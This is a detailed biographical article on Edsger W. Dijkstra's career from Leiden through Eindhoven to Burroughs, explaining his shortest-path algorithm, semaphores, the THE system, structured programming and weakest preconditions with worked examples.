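# Edsger W. Dijkstra: his career and work, from Leiden to Austin

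## How did a student of theoretical physics become a programmer?

Edsger Wybe Dijkstra (1930–2002) was a Dutch computer scientist who argued, from the 1960s onward, that programming should be a branch of mathematics. He studied physics at the University of Leiden and worked in turn at the Mathematisch Centrum, a mathematical research institute in Amsterdam; the technical university in Eindhoven; the Burroughs Corporation, an American computer manufacturer; and the University of Texas at Austin. Much of the record of his early years comes from his own later accounts, which differ slightly in places.

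### Leiden, Cambridge, Amsterdam

As a schoolboy in Rotterdam, Dijkstra wanted to study law and represent his country at the United Nations. In *From my Life* (1993), a short autobiography, he wrote that his final grades were better than most of his teachers had ever seen, and that older people then talked him into science. He went to Leiden in 1948. When he passed his midway examination early, in 1951, his father rewarded him with a three-week course in Cambridge on programming the EDSAC, one of the first working electronic computers. Dijkstra still planned to become a theoretical physicist and thought a computer might be useful.

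Dijkstra needed a letter of recommendation to get a travel grant for the trip, so he went to see Adriaan van Wijngaarden, head of the Computation Department at the Mathematisch Centrum, who had taken the same course a year earlier. In *A programmer's early memories*, Dijkstra (1980) recalled that he showed van Wijngaarden two small discoveries, one of them a way of converting decimal numbers to base eight on a desk calculator, and was offered a job before the trip began. In *Edsger Dijkstra*, a biographical essay, Apt (2020), a computer scientist who knew him, writes that the two men met in Cambridge. Dijkstra's account is probably right, since it is more detailed and explains the meeting by the grant and the letter. He started in March 1952, working two days a week, and was the first person in the Netherlands with the job title "programmer".

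At first there was hardly anything to program. The institute's relay machine, the ARRA, was so unreliable that for its official opening the staff had it print a table of random numbers, in which nobody would notice a mistake. Its replacement ran from December 1953 with 25 kinds of instruction and a memory of 1,024 words. A programmer wrote out the instructions one at a time (fetch the number in this cell, add that one, store the result, jump elsewhere if it is negative) and punched them on paper tape. There was no compiler to translate a more readable notation into the machine's own instructions. The memory was also unreliable, so for one long overnight calculation Dijkstra and a colleague replaced the three instructions that added 1 to a number with loops that did the sum, checked it by subtraction and repeated it until the check gave zero.

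Dijkstra used one failure from those years to illustrate how primitive programming then was. He had tried to write a program that, given the numbers 1 to N in some order, would produce the next order in the alphabetical sequence. He gave up after two hours, but in the early 1970s he solved the problem in his head in twenty minutes. He attributed the earlier failure to thinking in single instructions and jumps, and admitted that in the 1950s he "did not even know what a loop was".

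Dijkstra wondered whether programming was work for a scientist. In 2001 he told the historian Philip Frana that he had envied the engineers, who could say their competence consisted of knowing everything about triodes and pentodes, while he could point to nothing similar (Frana and Misa, 2010, *An Interview With Edsger W. Dijkstra*). In 1955 he took his doubts to van Wijngaarden, who agreed that programming had no scientific content yet, but told him that computers were here to stay and suggested that he might be one of the people to supply that content. CWI, as the Mathematisch Centrum is now called, quotes his 1972 Turing Lecture, in which he said, "When I left his office hours later, I was another person."

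Dijkstra usually said that he chose programming because it was the greater intellectual challenge. *From my Life* adds more practical reasons. Hendrik Kramers, the physicist who had accepted him as a student, had died; Dijkstra did not like Kramers's successor; and the laboratory work required at Utrecht did not fit with a half-time job in Amsterdam. These circumstances forced him to choose, and van Wijngaarden's encouragement led him to choose programming. He took his Leiden degree in 1956 as a formality. By his account, the physicists now regarded him as a deserter and the mathematicians held computing in contempt. When he married in 1957, the city of Amsterdam refused to record "programmer" as his profession.

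### A contract for a machine that did not exist

Two former physics students, Bram Loopstra and Carel Scholten, built the institute's computers. Before they started on a new one, Dijkstra usually wrote its manual, a complete account of what each instruction would do. All three had to agree to it. Loopstra and Scholten then built a machine that matched the manual while Dijkstra separately wrote the basic software, and both were ready about a year later.

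The 1953 manual for the second ARRA, which Dijkstra drafted, opens with a promise to describe "what the machine does, and not how the machine works". His colleagues nicknamed it "The Appalling Prose" because he had drafted it as thoroughly as a legal document. In *What led to "Notes on Structured Programming"* (2001), he called such a text a prescription, meaning that if the hardware and the manual disagreed, the hardware was wrong.

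For most of the year, Dijkstra had no machine to run his programs on. He had to convince himself on paper, from the definitions of the instructions alone, that a program would work, because he could not run it and patch it when it failed. Slips of the pen did not worry him much, since they would show up once the machine ran and were easy to correct. He later claimed that testing had always turned out to be superfluous, though we have only his word for this. He assumed that this way of working was normal, and was amazed to read in an American article that software was late because programmers could not get enough time on the hardware.

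### The interrupt

With the X1, which Loopstra and Scholten began designing in September 1956, errors were no longer sure to be apparent. An electric typewriter needed about a tenth of a second to print a character, a long time by electronic standards, and leaving the calculator idle meanwhile was wasteful. The program could check periodically whether the typewriter had finished, but frequent checks slow the calculation and infrequent ones leave the typewriter waiting. An interrupt avoids both problems. A separate circuit detects the typewriter's "finished" signal. The processor then completes its current instruction, leaves its program, runs a short routine that deals with the typewriter, and returns to where it was.

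Dijkstra panicked, by his own account. Nobody could predict when the signal would arrive, so a faulty program might fail only when the signal arrived between two particular instructions, then work when it was run again. On the earlier machines he could find a mistake by stepping through a program one instruction at a time, but here the mistake might never recur. He held up the decision for about three months, until Loopstra and Scholten flattered him into accepting.

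Dijkstra first asked whether the processor could always save the complete state of the interrupted program and restore it afterwards as if nothing had happened, since everything else depended on this. According to *My recollections of operating system design*, he failed to prove that it could, then showed that it could not with the proposed hardware. The problem was in the instructions for switching the interrupt on and off. Loopstra and Scholten checked the argument and changed the design. Dijkstra conceded that the fatal sequences of events were very unlikely, but that was what concerned him, because no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed them.

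The routines he then wrote came to slightly over 900 instructions, and the factory wired them permanently into every X1 before anyone could test them. He remembered the interrupt handler as flawless. He told Frana that IBM later took a different approach with its System/360, equipping one or two machines with a monitor that recorded the exact time of every interrupt so that engineers could reproduce a failure. Amsterdam could not have afforded the extra hardware. The X1 routines became his doctoral thesis, *Communication with an Automatic Computer*, which he defended on 28 October 1959 with van Wijngaarden as supervisor.

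### The shortest path

Dijkstra became famous for a demonstration program. The ARMAC, the machine before the X1, was ready in the summer of 1956, and for its opening the institute wanted a demonstration whose problem and answer visitors without mathematics could understand. Dijkstra had the machine find the shortest route between any two cities on a simplified road map of the Netherlands. He chose 64 cities because six binary digits are enough to number them. He said he worked out the method in about twenty minutes, without pencil or paper, on a café terrace in Amsterdam with his fiancée, Ria Debets, who was also a programmer at the institute. *Edsger Wybe Dijkstra* (Hoare, 2003), an obituary by a close colleague, dates the discovery to 1957, which cannot be right because the ARMAC had already opened by then.

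The method is an algorithm, an exact procedure that a machine can follow without judgment to reach the answer in a finite number of steps. It starts by giving the starting city a distance of 0 and every other city a provisional distance of infinity. Each step then takes the city with the smallest provisional distance, among those whose distances are not yet final, and makes that distance final. For each road leading out of that city, the algorithm adds the road's length to the city's final distance. If the sum is smaller than the provisional distance of the city at the other end, the sum replaces it.

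The example below shows the search from Rotterdam along six roads with invented lengths: Rotterdam–Utrecht 5, Rotterdam–Amsterdam 7, Utrecht–Amsterdam 4, Utrecht–Zwolle 9, Amsterdam–Groningen 18 and Zwolle–Groningen 10.

| City settled | Final distance | Provisional distances afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotterdam | 0 | Utrecht 5, Amsterdam 7 |
| Utrecht | 5 | Amsterdam 7, Zwolle 14 |
| Amsterdam | 7 | Zwolle 14, Groningen 25 |
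| Zwolle | 14 | Groningen 24 |
| Groningen | 24 | none |

Amsterdam's number stays at 7 in the second row because the detour through Utrecht would total 9. Groningen's number is 25 at first, by way of Amsterdam, and drops to 24 when the search settles Zwolle. If the search also records which neighbour each city's current number came from, it can trace the route backwards from Groningen through Zwolle and Utrecht to Rotterdam.

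A settled distance is final, provided that no road has negative length. Suppose the search is about to settle a city at distance d. Any other route to that city starts among the settled cities and must at some point leave them. Let X be the first unsettled city on the route. The stretch to X is at least as long as X's provisional distance, because the search has already tried the road that leads there from the settled cities. X's provisional distance is at least d, or the search would have picked X. The rest of the route cannot make the total smaller, because no road has negative length. With negative lengths the argument fails. If we add a one-way link of length −3 from Amsterdam to Utrecht, Utrecht is only 4 from Rotterdam by way of Amsterdam, but the search has by then fixed its distance at 5.

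Dijkstra did not hurry to publish. Mathematicians at the time saw no problem, because the number of routes is finite and so one of them must be the shortest. But with 64 cities, there are far too many routes to check one by one. The algorithm appeared in 1959, when the editor F. L. Bauer was looking for material for a new journal, *Numerische Mathematik*. The three-page paper also contained a second algorithm, which Dijkstra had devised to save copper wire in the back panel of the X1. It connects all the points with as little wire as possible by repeatedly adding the shortest link between a connected point and an unconnected one. On the map above, it picks Utrecht–Amsterdam over Rotterdam–Amsterdam and joins the five cities with 28 units of road, compared with 31 for the shortest routes from Rotterdam.

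Others also discovered both algorithms. The Czech mathematician Vojtěch Jarník published the wiring method in 1930, and Robert Prim of Bell Laboratories published it in 1957. Most textbooks now name it after Prim. A group at the Case Institute of Technology led by Michael Leyzorek described essentially the same shortest-path method in a 1957 report, and P. D. Whiting and J. A. Hillier published it independently in 1960. Dijkstra's 1956 program seems to be earlier than the Case report, but his paper is later.

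With a data structure from the 1980s for finding the smallest provisional distance, the running time of Dijkstra's algorithm grows as m + n log n, where n is the number of cities and m is the number of roads. The logarithm comes from sorting, because the algorithm settles the cities in order of distance. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (Gholami and Hajiaghayi, 2026) illustrates this with a star, a map on which every road leads straight out from the start. There the distances can be read off the roads, and putting them in order is extra work.

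In 2024 Bernhard Haeupler and colleagues proved that Dijkstra's algorithm, with a suitable data structure, is optimal if the answer must list places in order of distance. It is not optimal if only the distances are needed. *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) gave a method for maps with one-way roads whose time grows as m(log n)^(2/3), where m is the number of roads and n the number of places. It was the first to beat Dijkstra's bound on such maps when roads are few, though a randomized method had done so for two-way roads in 2023. *A Faster Directed Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (Duan, Mao, Shu and Yin, 2026) reduced the exponent to about one half. For two-way roads, Gholami and Hajiaghayi have reached an expected time of m + n log log log n, which is linear for nearly every purpose.

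All these results concern how running time grows on very large inputs. *Faster Directed SSSP on Digraphs with Random Sparse Supports* (Grishin and Zabokritskiy, 2026) reduces the running time for typical sparse graphs by a further factor, but its new search starts only when the graph has more than about 2^4095 points. The program runs Dijkstra's algorithm on smaller graphs, which include every graph that could exist.

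Researchers also made progress on both neighbouring problems in 2026. *Bellman-Ford in Almost-Linear Time* (2026) solves the case of negative lengths in time only slightly more than proportional to m, and Song's *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) solves the wiring problem in linear time without random choices.

### The ALGOL 60 compiler

Four days after the thesis defence, Dijkstra and his colleagues began to discuss a compiler for ALGOL 60, a programming language that an international committee was finishing. Nobody in Amsterdam had written a compiler, and the X1 had 4,096 words of memory. Van Wijngaarden wanted them to build on the work of a visiting American, Harry Huskey. Dijkstra thought that work was a mess and banged his fist on the table to get out of using it. He said it was the only time he ever did so.

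The hardest new feature was recursion, which lets a procedure call itself. To compute 3 × 2 × 1, for example, a procedure can multiply 3 by its own result for 2, which in turn needs its result for 1. Three calls are in progress at once, each with its own value of the same variable. If the compiler gives each variable one fixed cell in memory, the second value overwrites the first. A stack solves this by giving each new call a fresh block of memory on top of the previous one and freeing the block when the call ends. A stack can also be used to evaluate formulas. The compiler turns (a + b) × c into the sequence a, b, +, c, ×. The machine puts values on top of the stack as it meets them, and each operator replaces the top two values with their result. Dijkstra called himself one of the many programmers who invented a stack for recursion. The display was more his own idea. It is a small table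 that records where in the stack a procedure can find the variables of the procedures that enclose it.

He also helped get recursion into ALGOL 60. The draft report of December 1959 did not clearly allow it. Dijkstra told Frana that he telephoned the editor, Peter Naur, in Copenhagen and dictated a sentence that did, and that the rest of the committee overlooked it. This is his own account, but *Three Snapshots of Dijkstra's Career*, on the history blog Dijkstra's Cry, also credits him and van Wijngaarden with keeping a ban on recursion out of the language. They considered the ban a needless restriction and thought the language was simpler without it.

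Dijkstra and Jaap Zonneveld wrote the compiler, while Marlene Römgens and Fiek Christen wrote the routines that its translated programs relied on. The machine arrived in March 1960 and the system worked in August. Apt and CWI call it the first ALGOL 60 compiler, as does Gauthier van den Hove, who reconstructed the program for a 2019 doctoral thesis with "the First ALGOL 60 System" in its title. Hoare more carefully calls it the "first complete working compiler", a distinction that matters because Bauer, who had published the graph algorithms, organized a group to implement a subset of the language without recursion. Dijkstra estimated that he was more than a year ahead of Naur's team, his nearest competitor. Apt, Hoare and CWI, all close to Dijkstra or his institute, do not compare dates with the rival teams. It seems safe to say that the Amsterdam compiler was the first to handle the language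 with recursion included, but it is less certain that nobody had translated some part of ALGOL 60 earlier.

Dijkstra and Zonneveld guarded against two sorts of error in their compiler. To catch slips, each wrote out his own full copy, and they had both copies punched on tape and compared by machine, which revealed about two dozen differences. Faults of reasoning would have appeared in both copies, so they could only guard against these by arguing through each section until both were convinced. Their fourth test program already used a recursive procedure to compute a double sum, and it ran. They did not guarantee that the compiler was correct because, as Dijkstra admitted, they lacked the theory to do so. Repairs left it less clean than they had hoped, and his colleague F. E. J. Kruseman Aretz was still finding errors in it after Dijkstra moved to Eindhoven in 1962.

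## What did he do at Eindhoven that won the Turing Award?

Dijkstra won the 1972 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, mostly for work he did as a professor in Eindhoven. Much of that work goes back to a puzzle he set his colleagues in Amsterdam.

### Mutual exclusion

The puzzle, from 1959, concerned two programs running at the same time. Each repeats a cycle for ever, and one part of the cycle is a critical section, such as the use of a shared printer. The two must never be in their critical sections together. They can communicate only by reading or writing single values in a shared memory, and neither can assume anything about the other's speed. A program that spends a long time outside its critical section must not hold up the other, and the two must not block each other for ever at the entrance. (*From my Life* puts the puzzle after 1960, but Dijkstra's three later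 accounts all say 1959.)

The obvious solutions fail. Suppose the programs share one flag, and each waits until the flag is down, raises it and enters. Both may read the flag before either raises it, and then both enter. If each program instead has its own flag and raises it before checking the other's, they can never both enter, but they may raise their flags at the same moment and then wait for each other forever.

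Dijkstra's colleagues handed in many solutions, all wrong. He refuted each one with a sequence of events that made it fail, and they came back with more complicated programs, until he could no longer keep up. He then accepted a program only if it came with an argument for why it was correct. Dijkstra told Frana that the numerical mathematician Th. J. Dekker came back about three hours later with a perfect solution and its proof. Dekker had first worked out what he would have to prove, then written a program to fit the proof.

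Dekker's solution keeps the two flags and adds a shared variable, the turn, to settle ties. A program that needs to enter raises its flag and checks the other's. If the other flag is down, it enters. If both flags are up, the program whose turn it is keeps its flag up, while the other lowers its own and waits for the turn to change. When a program leaves, it gives the turn to the other and lowers its flag. The two can never be inside together, because each enters only after raising its own flag and then finding the other one down, and whichever raised its flag second would have found the other one up.

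In 1965 Dijkstra solved the problem for any number of programs in a one-page article that included the proof. Doug Ross, a colleague from the ALGOL committee, told him that nobody had published an algorithm with a proof of its correctness before.

A program waiting in Dekker's scheme wastes the processor's time, because it has to keep testing the flags. Around 1962 Dijkstra devised the semaphore, which avoids this. A semaphore is a shared counter that programs can change only by two operations, P and V, which Dijkstra (1968) defined in *The Structure of the "THE"-Multiprogramming System*. P lowers the counter by 1, and if the result is negative, the program stops and joins a waiting list. V raises the counter by 1, and if the result is zero or less, one program leaves the waiting list and may continue. Both operations are indivisible, so two performed at once have the same effect as one performed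 after the other.

To protect a printer, the counter starts at 1, and each program performs P before using the printer and V afterwards:

| Event | Counter | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | The printer is free |
| A performs P | 0 | A enters |
| B performs P | −1 | B waits |
| A performs V | 0 | A has left, and B enters |
| B performs V | 1 | The printer is free again |

Dijkstra got the idea for semaphores from the computer's typewriter. The computer had to wait if the typewriter was still printing the last character, and the typewriter had to wait if the computer had nothing to print. People minded only the first delay, because the computer was expensive, but Dijkstra saw that the two were logically the same. His first semaphores had only two values, for a full and an empty output register. When he showed them to Carel Scholten, one of the builders of the Amsterdam machines,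 Scholten immediately suggested letting them count higher, which made the method work for a queue of any length.

Dijkstra lectured about semaphores but did not publish them for several years. He was a consultant to Electrologica, the Dutch manufacturer of the X1, and hoped semaphores would help sell its next machine, the X8. In *My recollections of operating system design* he regretted this. IBM's System/360 had only a single on-off signal where the X8 had a counter, so if a device finished a second task before the processor had noticed the first, the second completion went unrecorded. He thought he would have served mankind better by helping IBM, "The Evil One", improve its product.

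### The THE system

In September 1962 Dijkstra became professor of mathematics at the technical university in Eindhoven. He later learned that he had been the department's third choice, after two numerical analysts had declined, and that his sandals, his beard and his "arrogance" had counted against him. For two years he taught numerical analysis because there was no one else to do it. Meanwhile he gathered a small group to write an operating system for the X8 the university had ordered. It became known as the THE system, after the Technische Hogeschool Eindhoven.

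The system kept several users' programs in progress at once, so that short jobs did not have to wait for long ones and the tape readers and printer stayed busy. Dijkstra and five collaborators wrote it, working on it about half their time. He gave the other five all the credit for building and verifying it. They were mostly mathematicians with five to eight years of university training. In the manuscript, *The structure of the THE-multiprogramming system* (1968), Dijkstra also wrote that a less qualified young man had found the work beyond his grasp and left, but the printed paper omits that sentence.

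The group built the system from sequential processes, which are programs that do one thing after another, considered without regard to their speed. Each user program was a sequential process, and so was the program that served each reader, punch or printer. Since no process could rely on another's speed, the programmers had to write every necessary wait into the code with P and V. Critics accused Dijkstra of throwing away useful information, because the speeds were often known. He replied that the university could now buy a faster printer without reprogramming anything.

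The processes were arranged in levels, and each level relieved those above it of one concern:

| Level | Task | What higher levels can ignore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Divides processor time among the processes | How many processors there are |
| 1 | Moves information between fast memory and a magnetic drum | Where information is stored |
| 2 | Handles conversations with the operator | That all processes share one console |
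| 3 | Manages the tape readers, punches and printer | Which actual device does the work |
| 4 | Runs the users' programs | |

The operator was level 5, "not implemented by us". The levels were ordered for practical reasons. The stock of messages to the operator might grow too big for the fast memory, so level 2 kept it on the drum and therefore had to be above level 1. The programs for the devices had to report breakdowns to the operator, so they were above level 2.

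The levels also made testing manageable. The group tested level 0 first, using small programs on top that forced it into every state that mattered, and added each level only after the one below had passed. By the time they reached level 1, the clock's interrupts mattered so little that one tester forgot the clock existed. Without the levels, they would have had to consider every possible order of interrupts from the clock and the drum, and Dijkstra thought exhaustive testing would have been an illusion.

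Halfway through the project, the group realized that the system might deadlock, with processes waiting for one another forever. If one process holds the reader and needs the printer, while another holds the printer and needs the reader, neither can continue. Dijkstra developed the banker's algorithm to prevent this. Each process declares in advance the most it will ever need, and the system grants a request only if all processes could still finish in some order. Suppose there are 10 units of storage. A holds 4 and may need 8, and B holds 2 and may need 7, which leaves 4 free. If B requests one more, the system makes it wait, because only 3 units would be left and A and B might each still need 4. If A requests one more, the system grants it, because the remaining 3 units are enough for A to finish and return all its storage.

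Dijkstra reported that testing had turned up only trivial coding errors, about one per 500 instructions, and that the group had found each within ten minutes at the machine. Testing was not finished when he wrote this, but he promised that the system would be "flawless". He based the promise on the proofs, which were supposed to cover the rare coincidences that tests would miss. There seems to be no independent count of errors from the years the system was in use, about five by his estimate.

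Hoare visited Eindhoven in the early 1970s and asked whether a deadlock was really impossible. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Edsger W. Dijkstra*, his hosts started a program that called itself without end, fed in an endless loop of paper tape, and had the operator override the system each time it refused to read more. The system eventually halted and printed a message that storage was exhausted and the operator should restart it. This had never happened before. Hoare was impressed that Dijkstra, after all his research on deadlock, had still set aside scarce fast memory for that message in case something went wrong.

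Software makers in industry told Dijkstra that the system was a model job but had worked only because the project was small and sheltered by a university. He answered that the larger the project, the more essential the structure. He had no large project to support this opinion, and a year later he conceded in *Structured programming*, a paper for a NATO conference in Rome, that he had no experimental evidence yet for really large programs.

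The department was not impressed either. It objected to the doctoral thesis on deadlock and the banker's algorithm by Nico Habermann, one of the five, because it was unclear how much of the work he had done himself. Another member, Cor Ligtmans, then refused to write a thesis at all. In 1968 the department disbanded the group, and most of its members left the university. Dijkstra believed that the mathematicians were not used to group work and had begun to fear a rival. The post *winter 1970/71* on the blog Dijkstra's Cry quotes his complaint that he had gone from "esteemed colleague to dangerous competitor". None of these accounts gives the department's side. In 2026 the university selected the THE system as part of its heritage.

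### The go to letter

A go to statement makes a program jump to another place in its text. The IEEE Computer Society traces Dijkstra's campaign against it to a meeting near Vienna in 1964, where van Wijngaarden showed that one could replace every jump with a procedure call that never returns. Dijkstra spent the evening writing programs that needed no jumps, and the next day he told people that many of the programs had become simpler and none had become harder. The working group named in this account did not exist until 1969, so its details may not be reliable. In 1967 he explained his reasons to Brian Randell and others at a conference in Tennessee, and they urged him to publish.

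Dijkstra begins his argument in *A Case against the GO TO Statement* by asking what we must write down, if we stop a running program at an arbitrary moment, to be able to bring it back to the same point. For a plain list of instructions, a pointer to one place in the text is enough, even if the program chooses between alternatives. If it calls procedures, we need one pointer for each call in progress. For each loop, we also need the number of the current repetition. These pointers and counts work like coordinates, and the programmer does not have to maintain them.

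We need such coordinates because the meaning of a variable depends on how far the program has run. Suppose a program counts the people in a room by adding 1 to *n* whenever someone enters. After someone enters but before the addition, *n* is one too low. To reason about *n*, we must be able to identify the points at which this is so. Unrestricted jumps make it very hard to find useful coordinates. We could still count the instructions carried out since the start, but nobody could tell from that count whether *n* is up to date.

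Niklaus Wirth, the editor, published the article as a letter in March 1968 to get it out faster, and changed the title to "Go To Statement Considered Harmful". Dijkstra complained that many who cited it had read only the title. The title also became a template for articles calling all sorts of things harmful, including one about Dijkstra. The text is more moderate than the title. In it, Dijkstra acknowledges that the objection was not new and advises against removing jumps mechanically, since the result may be no clearer than the original.

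The replies mostly concerned exceptions. Knuth and Floyd (1970), in *Notes on Avoiding "GO TO" Statements*, tested the idea on two typical tasks, one of them searching a table. Suppose a program looks up a name and adds it if it is missing. With a go to, the program can leave the search as soon as it finds the name and skip the adding. With only simple loops, it has to check afterwards why the search ended. Wulf, in *A Case Against the GOTO*, took Dijkstra's side but granted that some jumps are harmless. He thought these fell into a few kinds and that a language could provide a special statement for each.

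Donald Knuth gave the fullest answer in 1974, in *Structured Programming with go to Statements*. He agreed that programs should have a clear structure, but showed cases where a jump made a program faster or easier to read, and others where it was better to remove it. He also quoted a letter in which Dijkstra asked Knuth not to think him dogmatic about jumps and worried that others were making a religion of the subject. The two positions were closer than the titles suggest. Programming languages have largely adopted Wulf's approach, with special statements for leaving a loop early.

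### Notes on Structured Programming

After the department disbanded his group, Dijkstra was depressed for more than half a year. He had come to see the compiler and the THE system as finger exercises, and was frightened by the next question, which was how people manage to do difficult things at all. He wrote *Notes on Structured Programming* (1969) as therapy, partly in hospital, and sent about twenty copies to friends abroad. They photocopied it, and he later met people who treasured a fifth- or sixth-generation copy.

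The *Notes* begin with the limits of testing. The X8 had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. Trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years, so nobody could establish by testing alone that even this one component was correct. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show "the presence of bugs, but never … their absence", and that programmers must write programs whose correctness they can see from the text. This is more urgent for larger programs. If a program has 100 parts and each has a 99 percent chance of being right, the whole program has only about a 37 percent chance.

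He named three mental aids for understanding a program: enumeration, mathematical induction and abstraction. One of his example programs finds the remainder of a division while dividing only by 2. To divide 100 by 7, it doubles 7 until the result exceeds 100, which gives 112. It then halves this number repeatedly, subtracting each result from what remains of the 100 unless the result is larger. Subtracting 56, 28 and 14 leaves 2. The next halving gives 7, which is too large to subtract, and the program stops with the remainder 2.

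Enumeration means going through the steps and cases one by one. Before each round, the remainder is smaller than the current number. After the halving, it is smaller than twice the new number. If it is at least as large as the new number, the subtraction brings it below that number, and otherwise it was below already. So the statement is still true at the end of the round. Induction extends this to any number of rounds, because if the statement is true at the start and every round preserves it, it is true at the end. Since the program only subtracts multiples of 7, what is left must be the remainder.

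Abstraction means naming a piece of program and then relying only on what it does, not how it does it. In the Rome paper, Dijkstra calculated how much reasoning this saves. Suppose a program makes ten choices in a row, each between two alternatives. Checking both alternatives of each choice takes 20 steps, and then treating each choice as a single step adds 10, for a total of 30. Following every possible path separately takes 10,240 steps, because there are 1,024 paths of ten steps each.

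To keep these aids usable, Dijkstra restricted programs to three forms: one step after another, a choice between steps, and a repeated step. Each has one entrance and one exit, so a reader can treat it as a single action. Excluding free use of the go to statement was a consequence of this restriction, not its purpose. He did not expect programmers to write out a proof for every loop, and admitted that the length of his own proof for a simple loop infuriated him.

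In *What led to "Notes on Structured Programming"*, Dijkstra accused IBM of stealing the term, and Harlan Mills, a mathematician at the company, of reducing the idea to the abolition of the go to. We have only his word for the theft, and the charge against Mills seems unfair. In 1972 Mills wrote *Mathematical Foundations for Structured Programming*, which treats a program as a mathematical function from its starting state to its final state and uses this to prove programs correct piece by piece. That is close to what Dijkstra wanted. Many companies did reduce structured programming to little more than a rule against jumps, but Mills's version was much richer.

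### The award and the software crisis

In 1972, Franz Alt of the Association for Computing Machinery telephoned from the United States to tell Dijkstra that he had won the Turing Award. All six earlier winners had been native English speakers at famous British or American institutions, and he could hardly believe it. When he told his department chairman, the chairman answered, "In the world of computing, they are rather lavish with prizes, aren't they?"

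The citation, read by Doug McIlroy of Bell Laboratories, lists words that Dijkstra had coined or promoted, among them "semaphore", "deadly embrace" (his name for deadlock) and "structured programming". But according to the citation, he won the award for his style, his insistence that programs should be composed correctly, "not just debugged into correctness". The THE system mattered to the award because it demonstrated this approach in practice.

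In his lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra argued that computers had become thousands of times more powerful and people's ambitions had grown with them, but programming methods had not kept up. He thought programmers should accept how little the human mind can hold and write only programs they can fully understand, developing each program together with its proof. He did not think better tools alone would help. He wrongly predicted that before the end of the 1970s programmers would be able to build the most demanding systems of the day for a small fraction of the cost and almost without errors.

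The lecture also popularized the phrase "software crisis". Dijkstra said that talk of a crisis had been blasphemy until October 1968, when participants at a NATO conference on software engineering in Garmisch, Germany, openly admitted there was one. Historians long repeated this account and described the conference as a meeting of everyone with a stake in programming. Haigh (2010), in *Dijkstra's Crisis*, found the phrase only once in the proceedings, in an editorial aside. Of the 53 full participants, 28 had contributed to ALGOL or to related languages and compilers. None came from the banks, insurers and manufacturers that employed most of the world's programmers. One speaker said that 99 percent of computers worked tolerably well.

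Several of the leading figures had just fallen out with the ALGOL committee over its new language, ALGOL 68, which Dijkstra's old mentor van Wijngaarden had designed. Two months after Garmisch, Dijkstra drafted a minority report that called the language obsolete as a programming tool. Haigh thinks Dijkstra and his allies used the talk of crisis to argue that a small, mathematically trained elite should replace large teams of ordinary programmers.

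Haigh makes a strong case about the phrase, since anyone can check the count. His account of the motives also fits Dijkstra's 1977 comment that good programming was probably beyond the average programmer of the day. But the troubles were real. Haigh quotes complaints about late and faulty systems from as early as 1961, and in a companion draft, *Crisis, What Crisis* (2010), he traces them back to the 1950s. If anything, these complaints make it harder to believe that nobody dared mention the troubles before Garmisch.

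In the autumn of 1972 another colleague, the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, proposed a mass undergraduate programming course to earn money for a graduate programme in "genuine mathematics". Dijkstra decided to leave. He first approached Philips, the electronics company in Eindhoven, for a job, and on 1 August 1973 he became a research fellow of the Burroughs Corporation.

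## Did he succeed in making programming a branch of mathematics?

While with Burroughs, Dijkstra developed a calculus for programs, a set of rules for working out on paper whether a program will do what its author wants. Software that checks programs still relies on it, but few programmers adopted the way of working he built around it.

### The Burroughs fellowship

As a research fellow, Dijkstra worked mainly in a small study on the second floor of his house in Nuenen, a village near Eindhoven. Burroughs expected him to visit the United States a few times a year and otherwise to do his own research. According to Apt, he worked there with an Olivetti portable and a pair of telephones, and Burroughs paid for all calls on one of them, however distant. Because Dijkstra put his home address on his reports, some readers assumed that Burroughs had opened an office in Nuenen.

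Dijkstra still worked at the university one day a week. *Edsger Wybe Dijkstra (1930–2002)*, a portrait Apt wrote soon after Dijkstra's death, describes the "Tuesday Afternoon Club", where Dijkstra and his colleagues picked apart scientific articles, including their notation and language. On Fridays he worked with Carel Scholten, who had suggested the counting semaphore.

### Weakest preconditions

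In 1967 the American computer scientist Robert Floyd proposed attaching statements about the variables to points in a program's flowchart, and proving that each statement is true whenever the program reaches that point. Two years later Hoare turned the idea into rules for reasoning about the text of a program. With these rules one can prove that if a certain condition is true at the start, and the program stops, another condition is true at the end.

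Dijkstra did not take to Floyd and Hoare's formal approach at first. In *Edsger W. Dijkstra: a Commemoration* (2021), Hoare recalled that Dijkstra wrote his proofs informally and called the formal rules "grocery". Dijkstra later admitted that he had been "really slow" to see what Floyd and Hoare had done. In the autumn of 1973 he took up Hoare's approach and tightened it.

Dijkstra tightened the clause "and the program stops". For example, a loop might subtract 1 from a whole number x until x is 0. Hoare's rules let us prove that x is 0 when the loop ends, whatever its starting value, but if x starts at −3, the loop never ends. Dijkstra asked for the exact condition on the starting state under which the program is certain to stop with the wanted result. Here that condition is x ≥ 0. He called it the weakest precondition because it excludes no starting state that would work. The condition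 x ≥ 100 also guarantees success, but it excludes starting values that would work, such as 7.

He wrote wp(S, R) for the weakest precondition of a program S and a wanted result R. In *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (1975), he took the position that we know the meaning of a program well enough if we can work out wp(S, R) for every R. The rules for doing so run backwards, from the result to the start:

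- **Assignment.** The instruction x := E gives x the value of the expression E. To find its weakest precondition, take R and replace every x in it with E.
- **Sequence.** For S1 followed by S2, first find the weakest precondition of S2, then use that as the wanted result of S1. In symbols, wp(S1; S2, R) = wp(S1, wp(S2, R)).

Suppose the program is x := x + 1; y := 2x, and we want y ≥ 10 at the end. Working backwards from the last instruction, we replace y with 2x and get 2x ≥ 10, or x ≥ 5, which must be true after the first instruction. Replacing x with x + 1 then gives x + 1 ≥ 5, or x ≥ 4, so we can find which starting values work without following the program forwards. If x starts at 4, the program ends with y = 10, and if x starts at 3, it ends with y = 8.

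### Guarded commands

The same paper introduced a small programming language based on guarded commands. A guarded command has a condition in front of it, the guard, and the program may carry out the command only when the guard is true. This program gives m the larger of x and y:

```
if x ≥ y → m := x
▯  y ≥ x → m := y
fi
```

The program picks a command whose guard is true, and fails if there is none. The weakest precondition of this choice is therefore that at least one guard is true and that every command whose guard is true leads to the desired result.

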